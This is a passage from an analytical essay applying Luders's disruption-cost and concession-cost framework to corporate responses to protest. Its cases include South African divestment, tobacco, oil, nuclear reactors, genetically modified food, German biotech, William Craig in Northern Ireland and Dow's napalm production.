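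Events in South Africa added to the pressure. On 20 July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency in response to unrest in the black townships. Chase Manhattan, a New York bank, stopped rolling over its loans to the country, and other American banks followed. South Africa then suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. A campaign report in the AAM Archives, the online archive of Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement, cites the episode as proof of how much the country relied on foreign money. The rand also fell, so the same local profit was worth fewer dollars.

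In the autumn of 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned most new American investment in South Africa, some imports from the country and some high-technology exports to it. It did not require companies to leave, but those that stayed could hardly grow. In December 1987 Congress also ended a tax credit that let companies subtract tax paid in South Africa from their US tax. The Los Angeles Times' *Tax Law Could Hit U.S. Firms in South Africa* (1987) calls this the first direct financial penalty on American firms there. House aides expected the change to raise $23 million if all 163 remaining firms stayed, an average of about $140,000 each.

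| Pressure | What it cost a company that stayed | Companies most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and pension funds selling shares | Almost nothing visible in the share price | None in particular |
| Shareholder resolutions | Bad publicity and directors' time | Listed companies |
| Consumer boycotts | Lost customers at home | Banks, petrol companies |
| City and state purchasing bans | Lost public contracts | Suppliers to governments |
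| Unrest, debt crisis, weak rand | Lower profits in dollars | All foreign owners |
| 1986 Act | Little chance to expand | American companies |
| 1987 tax change | Part of every year's profit | The most profitable American companies |

The debt crisis and the weak rand affected foreign owners of every nationality, but American companies were much more likely to leave. A note in *Think Globally, Punish Locally* (1998), an essay on private human rights campaigns, reports that 202 of 313 American investors (65 percent) withdrew between 1984 and 1990, compared with 131 of 574 (24 percent) from other countries. Pressure from American cities and laws is the most likely reason for the gap, though British firms may also have had more to lose because their holdings were older and larger.

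### Barclays, Mobil and Shell

The Anti-Apartheid Movement (AAM) began its campaign against Barclays in 1970, when the bank was helping to finance the Cabora Bassa dam in Mozambique. AAM Archives' *The Disinvestment Campaign* reports that protesters disrupted annual meetings and student unions forced campus branches to close. By the mid-1980s the bank's share of student accounts had fallen to 17 percent, according to Forward to Freedom's *Barclays and Shell*. An AAM leaflet lists Coventry, Norwich and several London boroughs among the councils that had moved their accounts elsewhere.

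Barclays first reduced its holding in its South African bank from just over 50 percent to 40 by declining to buy new shares in 1985. It sold the rest in November 1986, and the Los Angeles Times' *Barclays’ Exit Biggest Pullout Yet in S. Africa* (1986) gives figures for both the concession and disruption costs. The holding was worth around $300 million, but Barclays sold at a discount and took payment in "financial rands", which had a separate exchange rate for money leaving the country. At that rate it could bring home only about $113 million. The president of the National Union of Students claimed that the bank had lost 12,000 accounts because of the boycott.

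If those accounts had been the whole disruption cost, Barclays would have given up more than $15,000 to recover each one, and few students can have been worth that much to a bank. Barclays' chairman, Timothy Bevan, called the loss of business "noticeable but not significant". He may have been playing it down, but others also indicated that the bank was thinking about more than students. The chairman of its South African bank said head office in London could no longer accept the difficulties that South Africa caused its operations elsewhere. Barclays wanted to grow in North America, where its South African holding was a serious liability.

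The $187 million gap also overstates what leaving cost. Financial rands were the only way to take capital out, so a later sale would probably have met a similar discount. Profits were declining as well. The share price rose on the news and fell back once investors understood the terms, so they seem to have weighed both sides within a day. The movement won after sixteen years of campaigning, when the South African business was worth less to Barclays than it had been for decades.

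Standard Chartered had few branches in Britain for students to boycott and a much bigger stake to lose, so Luders's grid would classify it as a resister. In November 1986 it had no immediate plans to sell, but it sold the following year, so its place on the grid must have been less secure than it looked.

Mobil insisted after 1986 that it would not give in to pressure. In April 1989 it announced that it was leaving, and its chairman, Allen Murray, blamed the tax law, saying American companies now paid an effective rate of 72 percent on South African earnings. If the 34 percent American corporate rate applied to what was left after South African tax, the law cut what a company kept from about $42 of every $100 it earned to $28, a fall of a third. A South African labour magazine, also on South African History Online, estimated that the law cost Mobil at least 12 million rand in 1988, roughly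 $5 million. That is consistent with a fall of a third, since Mobil still expected to earn $10 million from the operation.

The buyer, the South African mining group Gencor, did not pay the American tax, so the same refinery and petrol stations were worth more to it than to Mobil. Gencor paid over $155 million, more than fifteen times the annual profit Mobil expected. Mobil said this was more than it thought the future earnings were worth, so by its own estimate it lost nothing by conceding. The $140 million loss it reported mostly reflected value the business had already lost.

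Murray had a motive for blaming Congress, since crediting the protesters would have encouraged them. But the timing supports his account, and so does the case of Shell, which also sold petrol in South Africa but stayed. Shell was joint owner of one of the country's biggest refineries. According to AAM Archives' *Barclays and Shell*, activists drove a model tank to its London offices in November 1986, on a day of action with groups in five other countries, and the movement launched a total boycott in March 1987. *Renegotiating Responsibility* (Skovgaard, 2018) describes that campaign as losing momentum by the end of the 1980s.

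As an Anglo-Dutch group, Shell did not lose the American tax credit on its South African profits. The boycott of Shell may also have been weaker than the one against Barclays, because a student who opened an account elsewhere might stay with that bank for life, whereas a driver who avoided Shell could go back the next week. A comparison of two oil companies cannot prove that tax made the difference, and Shell may have valued its refinery more than Mobil did, but a tax difference worth a third of the profit is large.

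### Staying with a code, leaving with a contract

Many companies looked for a concession that was cheaper than leaving but would still satisfy some of their critics. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a minister and the first African American on the board of General Motors, proposed rules for American firms in South Africa. SMU's *Constructive Engagement and the Sullivan Principles* lists fair employment, fair pay and unsegregated workplaces among them. A company could follow these rules and keep making the same goods for the same customers. Goodyear defended staying by saying there was "no apartheid in our company".

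*How Sanctions Work*, in its chapter *Disinvestment by Multinational Corporations*, concludes that corporate codes such as the Sullivan Principles helped only a few South Africans, mostly company employees, and that only withdrawal from critical industries made multinationals an effective force for political change. Signing a code also did not permanently protect a company from pressure to withdraw. *South African Disinvestment*, a statistical study, found that firms with many institutional shareholders were more likely to run fair employment and social programmes for their black workers, and also more likely to leave. The same shareholders seem to have pushed first for these programmes, the cheaper concession, and then for withdrawal, the more expensive one. Withdrawal could leave workers with a less progressive employer.

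Other companies sold their South African operations but kept doing business there. In late 1986 General Motors, IBM, Coca-Cola and Kodak, all prime targets, announced that they were leaving, but only Kodak stopped supplying the country. Coca-Cola would sell syrup to the new owners under an exclusive licence. IBM was negotiating a three-year contract to supply its products and a five-year one for spare parts, both renewable, and would earn interest on money it lent the buyers. General Motors had lost money in South Africa since 1981, while its market share fell from 12 to 5 percent. It would collect licence fees and sell car kits to its former plant.

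For a company in this position, the concession cost was much lower than for a real departure. The company kept most of its sales and escaped the laws aimed at firms with South African operations. Multinational Monitor points out that it also escaped the Sullivan Principles, and that GM and IBM could avoid the American ban on selling to the police and army. Cities had to decide whether such a company was still doing business in South Africa, and activists began rewriting the rules to cover licences and supply contracts.

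Mobil met the same objection. At its annual meeting in May 1989, two weeks after the announcement, church groups and New York City's pension fund proposed that it cut its remaining ties to South Africa and stop selling its products there, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The resolutions failed. Black unions in South Africa complained instead that companies were selling their businesses without compensating workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Model May Be Set for Future Disinvestment* reports that strikes and pressure from campaigners at home forced several companies to negotiate, and Mobil agreed to pay. Campaigners for withdrawal and the companies' workers could therefore push the cost of leaving in opposite directions.

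### Did selling shares matter?

The movement also targeted universities. Students could occupy buildings and embarrass trustees, while selling shares in companies active in South Africa cost a university little. *Financial Implications of South African Divestment* (Grossman and Sharpe, 1986) found that excluding only companies that had not adopted the Sullivan Principles barely changed a portfolio's returns, and that excluding every company active in South Africa had more effect. In November 1986 Yale chose the narrower exclusion and kept about $385 million of shares in other companies operating there. Swarthmore College sold its shares in all such companies and cut faculty salaries by 1 percent as a precaution.

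Kaempfer and colleagues noticed that universities seldom refused gifts from the companies whose shares they sold, and presumed that refusing would have cost too much. If so, the universities met a demand that cost them little and avoided one that would have cost them a lot, as Luders would predict.

By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how the value of banks and companies with South African operations changed when news broke of political pressure, shareholder pressure or a voluntary departure. They found little discernible effect and thought corporate involvement with South Africa was too small to produce one. They also suggested that the boycott had mostly moved shares to investors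 who did not care about apartheid.

One would expect this when a few investors sell for moral reasons. Suppose a share earns 10 a year and trades at 100. If universities sell and the price slips to 98, a buyer still gets 10 a year, which is now a better return, so other investors buy until the price recovers. The company loses nothing unless it is issuing new shares. *Professor gives lecture on limited fiscal impact of divestment* (Liu, 2014) reports a 2014 lecture in which Welch was still advising activists to look for other means.

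A small effect on the share price, however, is weak evidence that the campaign failed to influence companies. If a firm worth $10 billion has $50 million in South Africa, losing all of it should lower the share price by half a percent, which ordinary daily movements would hide. Mobil's shares fell by 50 cents, about 1 percent, on the day it announced its departure. The small effect suggests that disruption and concession costs were both tiny for a typical company, which would make it a conformer, likely to follow similar companies. After Barclays left, a West European diplomat predicted that firms with small subsidiaries would decide to go quietly. Leaving became the custom among American companies but not among those from other countries.

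Defenders of divestment also say it was never supposed to work through share prices. Skovgaard quotes a former member of the National Union of Students, who wrote that "nobody thought we'd end apartheid by bankrupting the regime" and that the aim was to delegitimize it. The Barclays case offers some support for this. Bevan said the lost profit was not substantial but had been "high-profile", and he cited the harder mood in Congress as a sign that attitudes had changed.

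According to the campaign history on South African History Online, many early supporters of divestment hoped to educate the public and prepare the way for federal sanctions. By early 1987, nineteen states and nine of the ten largest American cities had passed measures of their own, and some of these probably helped Congress reach the two-thirds majority it needed to override Reagan's veto. The campaign's connection with the tax law is looser. Charles Rangel, the congressman who sponsored the law, added it to a budget bill at the last minute, without discussion in committee. He said it was meant to be mainly "moral and symbolic", but it took about a third of Mobil's South African profit.

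## When the demand is to give up the main product

A core-product demand asks a business to stop or shrink the activity from which it earns most of its money. Some movements, for example, want cigarette companies to stop selling cigarettes or oil companies to stop producing oil. The concession cost of such a demand is close to the value of the whole company. It was much lower for stores that desegregated their lunch counters, which could keep running them, and for most companies that left South Africa, which earned nearly all their money elsewhere.

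### How much protest it would take

A boycott of a product can rarely force a company to give that product up. As with the Montgomery bus company's franchise, conceding would cost as much as a total boycott, so the company loses less by holding out if even a few customers stay. To succeed, protesters have to threaten something else the company owns or make the product not worth selling.

Suppose a company earns a share *s* of its profit from the product, and a protest would damage all its businesses equally. Conceding costs it *s*, so on Luders's rule it concedes only if the protest would destroy more than *s* of its total profit. A chain of shops that earns 1 percent of its profit from the product should therefore give in to a protest that threatens 2 percent. A company that earns 90 percent from it should hold out unless it expects to lose more than 90 percent of its total profit. Even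 the Montgomery boycott probably took away less than two thirds of the bus company's passengers.

On Luders's grid, almost every company asked to give up its main product is therefore a resister. The table compares four industries, with genetically modified food split between the shops and the seed companies.

| Product | Targets | Dependence on the product | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
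| Cigarettes | Tobacco companies | Very high | Lawsuits, taxes, smoking bans | Still on sale, to far fewer American smokers |
| Oil and gas | Oil companies | Very high | Lawsuits, shareholder votes, share sales | Climate targets, later weakened |
| Nuclear power | American electric utilities | Low to moderate | Protests, hearings, rising costs | About half of planned reactors cancelled |
| Modified food | European supermarkets and food makers | Very low | Campaigns aimed at shoppers | Most removed it from their own brands |
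| Modified seeds | Seed companies | High | Lost buyers, a halt to European approvals | Still on sale, mostly outside Europe |

### Cigarettes

Some tobacco companies also owned food brands. In the 1990s the campaign group Infact urged shoppers to boycott Kraft foods because Philip Morris owned Kraft. Kraft was a sensible target because the boycott put at risk profits that had nothing to do with smoking. But Philip Morris kept making cigarettes, and in 2007 its parent company, by then called Altria, separated from Kraft, which left shoppers with no Altria groceries to boycott.

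Lawsuits were more dangerous to the tobacco companies because damages can cover decades of past sales, so a company could lose more in court than its future cigarette sales were worth. From 1994, American states sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. Within days they raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, which passed much of the bill to smokers.

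The agreement left the product on sale and also dealt with the signers' fear of rivals. Small manufacturers that had not signed could have undercut the four that had, so the states passed laws that made non-signers pay into escrow accounts based on how much they sold.

Taxes, higher prices and indoor smoking bans reduced smoking without any company's consent. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 percent did in 2022. Philip Morris International, which took over the group's business outside the United States, became willing to discuss giving up cigarettes once it had another product to sell to smokers. It announced in 2016 that it wanted to replace cigarettes with heated tobacco and other smoke-free products. In 2024 these products brought in nearly two fifths of its revenue, but the company still sold more than 600 billion cigarettes.

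Shops that sold cigarettes were in a different position. When CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco in 2014, it expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, less than 2 percent of its revenue. It was also trying to win business from hospitals and health insurers, who thought it odd for a pharmacy to sell cigarettes.

### Oil companies and their targets

BP came closer than any other large oil company to accepting a demand to give up its main product. In 2020, when the pandemic had made oil very cheap, it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the figure to 25 percent in 2023, after prices had recovered, and dropped the target in February 2025. It planned instead to increase output, spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas, and cut planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. By then, BP's shares had done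 worse than its rivals', and Elliott, a hedge fund known for forcing changes at companies, had bought a stake.

BP's concession cost rose after it had promised to concede, because oil became more valuable and investors began to punish it for producing less. Because the promise was for 2030, BP also had years to reverse it, whereas a store that agreed to seat Black customers had to do so right away.

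Courts have had less effect on oil companies than on tobacco companies. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burned, by 45 percent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but would not set a percentage, and it doubted that selling less fuel would help if other sellers took over the customers. The environmental group that brought the case appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In March 2025 Shell announced that it would keep its oil output steady to 2030 and sell more gas.

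Shareholders have also won votes without changing the business much. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02 percent of Exxon's shares, persuaded larger investors to elect three of its candidates to the board. In 2024 Exxon bought Pioneer, a Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion, and in December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon spending through 2030 by about a third. The large investors may have cared more about improving how Exxon was run than about shrinking its oil business.

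Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to about a sixth in 2023. Most of the change came from power companies that switched to gas, which new drilling methods had made cheap, and later to wind and solar. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, helped by opposing permits for new coal plants and pressing for the closure of old ones. The power companies could still sell electricity made in other ways, but the mining companies had nothing to sell except coal. Peabody, the largest of them, went bankrupt in 2016, cleared much of its debt, and went on mining coal.

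### Reactors

American utilities that planned nuclear reactors were in much the same position as those that burned coal. They could give up a reactor and still sell electricity. Opponents could do little to reduce their sales, because until the late 1990s each utility had close to a monopoly in its area.

Residents began opposing a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1958, and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric abandoned it in 1964. Protests against nuclear power were most frequent in the 1970s. Federal regulators approved 253 reactors, and about half never opened. Piazza's dissertation, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016), written partly with the management scholars Fabrizio Perretti and Dan Wang, lists the usual explanations for this: slower growth in demand for electricity, construction overruns, stricter rules, the 1973 oil crisis and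 the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Piazza objects that these affected every unfinished reactor, yet utilities completed 67 in the 1980s and cancelled only 39.

An invented example shows how the same rise in costs could lead to both results. Two reactors will each be worth 1,000 when finished. The first needs another 600 of spending and the second only 100, so both are worth finishing. Then stricter rules and delays add 500 to each. Finishing the first now costs 1,100, so its owner cancels it, but the second costs only 600 to finish and its owner carries on. Protest that caused some of the delay would have helped to stop the first reactor even if the utility lost no customers. In Luders's terms, it would have reduced the concession cost below zero, because the utility saves money by giving up the reactor.

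Piazza and Perretti tested a different explanation, disapproval of the whole industry, on 214 reactors that utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000. They left out reactors that state governments or courts had stopped. They read about 5,700 New York Times articles on nuclear power and measured disapproval by the share that were negative. They measured each utility's dependence on nuclear power by the share of its generating units that were reactors.

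In the university summary *When Too Much Is Too Much*, Snoeren reports that utilities were much more likely to abandon reactors when disapproval was stronger. The effect was weaker, and could reverse, where nuclear power was a large part of the utility's business. This fits an explanation based on disruption and concession costs, but Piazza and Perretti attribute it to identity, arguing that managers defend an activity they see as central to their company. A utility with many reactors might also have kept them because it knew how to build them cheaply.

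Disapproval also had less effect when the newspaper published more about nuclear power, whereas King found that more coverage of boycotts brought more concessions. Piazza and Perretti think readers got used to the criticism. Their measure of disapproval changes from year to year but is the same for every utility in a given year, so anything else that hurt reactors in the same years, such as high interest rates, could account for part of its apparent effect.

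According to two other essays in the dissertation, protests were more likely to end in cancellation if they made fewer claims and used a wider range of tactics. Cancelling a reactor also seemed to encourage more anti-nuclear protest in nearby communities, whereas activists tended to turn to other causes after a utility completed one. A utility with several reactors planned would have had to count the added protest as a concession cost, much as Wal-Mart risked encouraging other towns to protest whenever it withdrew.

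Some utilities conceded because others paid much of the cost. The Long Island Lighting Company spent nearly $6 billion on a reactor at Shoreham, New York, but Suffolk County refused to take part in planning an evacuation. In 1989 the company agreed to hand the finished plant to the state for one dollar in exchange for being allowed to raise its prices for years. Through those increases, its customers, many of whom had opposed the reactor, paid for much of it.

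### Supermarkets and seed companies

In the late 1990s, campaigners in Europe wanted to keep genetically modified food, made mostly from soya and maize with added genes, out of the shops. Opposition in Britain rose from 33 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 1999, according to Eurobarometer surveys quoted by Mohorčich (2018) in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*. But in the summer of 1996, a tomato paste sold there in tins marked "genetically altered" had outsold its rivals.

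According to a collection of supermarket statements in Just Food, the British frozen food chain Iceland claimed that in May 1998 it became the world's first retailer to ban genetically modified ingredients from its own brand. Marks & Spencer followed in 1999. It told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* notes that only a small percentage of them had, and that even fewer actively wanted modified food. So neither the disruption cost nor the concession cost was large. Sainsbury's, then Britain's second-largest chain, made a similar promise within weeks, and the NZ Herald reports that seven European chains had done so by May 1999.

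This looks like the behaviour of conformers. Supermarkets that competed on the quality of their food may also have feared being the last to change. Marketing Week's *Big Food backtracks on Frankenstein projects* (2003) reported an August 2003 survey in which 27 percent of British shoppers said they would rather not buy modified food, but only 13 percent checked labels for it. A shop that kept modified soya would probably have lost few customers, but it had no reason to risk losing any.

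The French chain Carrefour found genetically modified ingredients in 516 of its 1,783 own-label products and had already replaced them in 286, Just Food reported. It did not have to give up any products, because it could use ordinary soya or maize, which other farmers were selling. Replacing the ingredients was still tedious. One British chain announced its plan in March and finished in July, but it had begun identifying the ingredients three years earlier, according to Farmers Weekly's *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*. Another spent over 18 months on the work.

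Greenpeace later surveyed 30 leading European retailers and 30 food and drink makers. According to *We won't sell it* (2005), an account of the survey by the campaign site GMWatch, 49 of the 60 kept genetically modified ingredients out of their own brands, at least in their main market.

Supermarkets gave in to campaigners over genetically modified soya in biscuits, but they were slower to grant the same campaigners' costlier demand for unmodified animal feed. Most farm animals ate modified soya or maize, and avoiding it meant changing how thousands of farmers fed them. One chain told Farmers Weekly that it had no plans to ban such feed. In 2004 the consumer magazine Which? found that 68 percent of shoppers wanted animals to have unmodified feed, yet almost all supermarkets' own-brand milk still came from animals given modified feed, according to GMWatch's *Public rejection of GM food mounts*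 (2004).

Seed companies such as Monsanto could not switch ingredients, because modified seed was their product, and they relied on buyers who could do without it. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argued that the industry's structure was a main reason the European movement succeeded, and developed the argument in a book with the political scientist William Munro. Once supermarkets refused modified ingredients, the food processors that supplied them no longer wanted modified crops, and farmers, including some outside Europe, stopped planting modified seed. The NZ Herald repeats a report that American maize exports to the European Union fell by 96 percent in a year.

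The chain worked so well in Europe because mergers had left a few large supermarkets in fierce competition. Their size let them dictate to suppliers, and the competition made them nervous enough to do it. In the United States, processors were more concentrated than retailers. Schurman and Munro (2009) concluded in *Targeting capital* that the British movement effectively closed its national market, while the American one had a negligible impact.

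American campaigners did win where a few prominent companies bought the crop and sold it to the public. Restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns against their chips, and farmers stopped growing genetically modified potatoes. Monsanto also shelved a modified wheat. But syrup from modified maize and oil from modified soya, which few shoppers could have identified, stayed in most American processed food. In China, farmers gave up modified tobacco in the mid-1990s after American cigarette makers worried that smokers would reject it.

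European governments then made it harder for seed companies to wait out the controversy. With help from environmental groups, Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg kept asking for more evidence on new crops until the approval system stalled. France and Britain stopped defending the technology, and the European Union approved no new crops from about 1998 until 2004.

Several large companies responded by cutting their investment in agriculture or selling those divisions, according to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*. Most of these firms had other products to sell. Novartis and AstraZeneca, both drug companies, combined their seed and pesticide businesses in 2000 to create Syngenta, which kept selling modified seed. Monsanto announced in October 2003 that it was pulling out of operations in Europe as part of what it called a wider restructuring,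 and denied that consumers had rejected its products. It also kept selling modified seed elsewhere. Farmers planted 39.9 million hectares of modified crops in 1999 and 185.1 million in 2016, according to Mohorčich. The seed companies never had to choose between conceding and ruin, because their business was growing even though they had lost most of the European market.

### Inside the German drug companies

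In the 1980s, German activists opposed all genetic engineering, including for medicines. They launched no successful boycott, since doctors choose most medicines, and no federal law restricted the technology until 1990. That law permitted most of what the activists opposed. Yet some of the country's largest drug companies moved their genetic engineering work abroad.

Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied six companies through archives and 18 interviews. They contrasted their approach with Luders's, which treats a company as a single decision-maker with defined interests. In their account, executives and scientists inside each company disagreed, and the movement weakened those who favoured the new technology. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticize it. Chemists who feared that biologists would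 displace them and managers of chemical divisions competing for the same money could both cite the public's moral objections.

The movement also caused delays. In 1985 the Green politician Joschka Fischer became environment minister of the state of Hesse, and his ministry blocked permits for the drug and chemical company Hoechst. Approval of Hoechst's plant took four years or more, whereas Boehringer Mannheim got permission within months to expand in conservative Bavaria. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent, while overspending on development by half cut it by only 10 percent.

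Suppose a new drug is expected to return 100 and a new chemical 80. A company that makes both will choose the drug. If a year's delay lowers the drug's return to 70, the company will choose the chemical or make the drug in another country. A company that makes only drugs has no chemical to choose. Weber and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF, which also made chemicals, invested in other businesses or moved their biotech work to places such as Berkeley and Boston. A former Hoechst executive recalled colleagues asking, "Why spend money on this biotech thing", when a chemical could pay off in two or three years. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which concentrated on medicines, kept their biotech work at home.

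The two Boehringer companies were also in places where the movement was weak, so location might explain the difference. Schering helps to separate the two explanations. It was in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and mostly stayed out of commercial biotechnology while it still made chemicals. In 1989 it began selling its chemical businesses, and the next year it bought two American biotechnology companies. Protesters were still active around it at the time, though one company is thin evidence.

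I don't think this study refutes Luders. When objectors delay a permit by four years, the movement has caused the company a loss, which belongs in the disruption cost even though nobody picketed a shop. Shame at the school gate is harder to quantify. The movement also got less than it wanted, because the companies moved the technology abroad and Germans kept using medicines made with it there.

### Buyers, lenders and companies that did change

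Campaigners against fossil fuels have tried to use banks the way European campaigners against genetically modified crops used supermarkets. A bank can refuse a coal mine a loan and lend the money to someone else, so its concession cost should be low. But an oil company refused by one bank can usually borrow from another, whereas a farmer has few other buyers for modified maize if a supermarket refuses it. Banks tried to solve this by acting together through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with support from the United Nations and committed its members to bring their lending into line with climate goals. The largest American banks left around the end of 2024, after pressure from Republican politicians raised the concession cost of membership, and the alliance shut down in October 2025.

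A few companies have given up their main product. The Danish energy company DONG burned a lot of coal and also produced oil and gas. In 2009, after local opposition, it dropped a plan for a large coal plant at Lubmin in Germany. In 2017 it sold its oil and gas fields and changed its name to Ørsted, and it became the world's leading developer of offshore wind farms. Protest helped stop one plant, but the larger change required a substitute for fossil fuels. Governments guaranteed prices for offshore wind, which was getting cheaper, and the Danish state, the company's majority owner, wanted cleaner power. Ørsted could also keep selling electricity to the same customers.

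The Ringling Bros. circus had no such substitute when it retired its elephants in 2016. Animal welfare groups had campaigned against its elephant acts for decades, and cities had begun to ban the hooked poles that trainers used. The circus's owner, Feld Entertainment, said that fighting each city's rules separately cost too much. Feld could absorb a loss if the decision proved wrong, because it also ran ice shows and monster truck events. Ticket sales were already falling, and they dropped faster than Feld had expected once the elephants were gone. The circus closed in May 2017 and reopened six years later without animals.

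## Where the cost calculation fails

Luders's argument can explain why the Ringling circus retired its elephants, since fighting different rules in every city had become expensive. If the circus had kept them, the argument could have explained that too, because people bought tickets to see elephants. The reasoning is circular when a researcher infers a target's costs from its decision and then uses those costs to explain the decision.

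### Estimating costs beforehand

The problem comes partly from the theory itself, because Luders let the measure of loss vary with the target. A researcher who picks the measure after the outcome is known can usually find one that fits.

As a safeguard, Luders looked for evidence of what targets thought at the time. How well this works depends on who produced the evidence and when.

| Evidence | Why it is independent | Weakness |
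|---|---|---|
| Minutes and memos from before the decision | The writers did not know the outcome | Few organizations release them |
| Forecasts by activists or analysts | They made them before the target decided | They may not know what managers fear |
| Sales figures | They do not depend on the target's explanation | They show past losses, not expected ones |
| Cost ratings by people who do not know the outcome | The outcome cannot influence them | Famous cases are hard to disguise |

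Forecasts also have to be more accurate than a simple guess. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 Southern cities that Biggs and Andrews studied had desegregated lunch counters. Guessing that no city would desegregate would have been right 73 percent of the time. Guessing that only the cities with an early sit-in would do so would have been right in 260 cities, or 78 percent. A forecast that also used concession costs would have to beat 78 percent to show that those costs improve the prediction.

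### The minister who did not waver

Turner and De Fazio found one clear exception to Luders's prediction in the Northern Irish cabinet of 1968. William Craig, the home affairs minister, held out although both costs were high for him. Loyalist groups had written to warn of retaliation if a civil rights march planned for 16 November in Derry went ahead.

Local police officers at first recommended letting the marchers walk their whole route. Craig replied with the loyalists' letters and raised the idea of banning all marches. A senior officer later reminded him in writing that the police had not advised a ban. A week after Craig imposed one, the police told the cabinet they could not enforce it. Most ministers thought they had to accept this, but Craig warned that lifting the ban might lead loyalists to take the law into their own hands.

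In December the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, dismissed Craig. The governing party's members of parliament then backed O'Neill by 28 votes to 4, according to NZPA-Reuter's *O'Neill Supported 28-4 by Party*. Craig kept opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio concluded that ideology and emotion had outweighed the cost calculation, and that Luders should count both among a target's costs.

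Luders could reply that Craig's forecast differed from his colleagues'. Craig told Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, that the IRA, the armed group fighting for a united Ireland, was using the civil rights movement. If Craig believed this, he would have expected conceding to cost far more than his colleagues did, and holding out would have looked like the smaller loss. On this reading, Craig's ideology affected his decision by distorting his forecast.

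Turner and De Fazio considered another defence of the theory, that Craig may have given up an office in a failing government to gain a following outside it. After his dismissal he led the Ulster Loyalist Association, and in 1972, when Britain suspended the Northern Irish government, he formed his own party. They did not think this defence saved the prediction, since he should still have wavered while he was a minister. A researcher could also defend the theory against almost any stubborn target by extending the period until resistance benefited the target. The defence would be much more convincing if a letter from 1968 showed Craig planning such a career. Wavering did not save O'Neill's office either, since he resigned a few months after dismissing Craig.

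Luders could also say that the target was the cabinet, which wavered and removed the minister who did not waver. This defense seems reasonable for an organization that can dismiss its dissenters, but it would help less if the dissenter were the prime minister.

Adding ideological costs to the theory, as Turner and De Fazio propose, would make it circular again unless researchers measured those costs separately. Otherwise they could explain any target that held out against its interests by saying that its convictions must have been worth more to it. A better test would be what the target had already given up for the same belief in earlier disputes.

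### Dow Chemical and napalm

In 1965 the US government asked Dow Chemical to bid for a contract to make napalm, the jellied petrol the air force was dropping in Vietnam. By 1967 Dow was the only producer, and students across the country were blocking its job interviews.

Some activists had estimated the costs in advance. The Satyagraha Foundation's *Nonviolent Program to Stop Napalm Production* estimated that napalm made up half of one percent of Dow's sales and earnings, and proposed a boycott of the company's weakest consumer product. The planners predicted that if the boycott worked, Dow would not "sacrifice 1% of their profits to keep 0.5%".

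The activists' estimate of napalm's importance to Dow was about right. In *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967), Dow's president, Herbert Doan, put napalm sales at around $5 million in 1966, less than half of one percent of the company's total, and expected about a quarter of one percent in 1967. TIME's *Students Ire Against Fire* reported napalm sales of $5.17 million for 1967, or half of one percent of Dow's worldwide sales of $1,034 million. TIME may have used the 1966 figure, which would explain why its percentage was about twice what Doan expected. About 100 of Dow's 35,000 employees worked on napalm. Doan also said napalm made up an even smaller share of profits than of sales, whereas the activists thought it was unusually profitable.

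Dow kept making napalm. Doan wrote that the board had reviewed its decision at length and saw "no other choice" while American soldiers needed the weapon. He told TIME that the decision was a matter of principle, not money.

Whether the cost calculation failed here depends on what the protests were costing Dow. Doan could detect no effect on sales. Recruiting mattered more, because Dow planned over 11,000 campus interviews that school year and fewer than 2,400 new chemical engineers a year were available to industry, but interviews were running ahead of the year before. The activists' prediction depended on an effective boycott, and in 1967 they did not have one. If protest was costing Dow less than half of one percent of its profits, holding out was also the cheaper choice.

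Refusing the contract might also have cost Dow more than the napalm sales. Its business with all branches of government came to less than 5 percent of sales, perhaps ten times as much as napalm. If the directors saw a 20 percent chance that refusing would lose them the rest of that business, the expected loss would be 0.5 + 0.2 × 4.5, or 1.4 percent of sales, nearly three times the activists' figure. No official is known to have threatened this, but Dow's lawyer pointed out that the government might be able to order the company to make napalm, in which case refusing would have achieved little.

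The best evidence against Luders comes from *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), a D.C. Circuit case over whether Dow's shareholders could vote on the company's production of napalm. The judges noted that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they decided to keep making napalm in spite of business considerations. As the judges understood it, the managers accepted harm to recruiting and public relations because they thought making napalm was right. If so, they believed that holding out would cost Dow more than giving in, and held out anyway.

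Managers had an obvious motive to say this, since few would want to admit making napalm for the money, but it is also plausible that they meant it. When so little is at stake either way, a company can act on its president's convictions. Luders's grid would class Dow as a conformer, a company that follows custom, and American manufacturers customarily filled government orders in wartime. Custom and conviction both favored filling the order, so we can't tell from this case which one explains Dow's decision.

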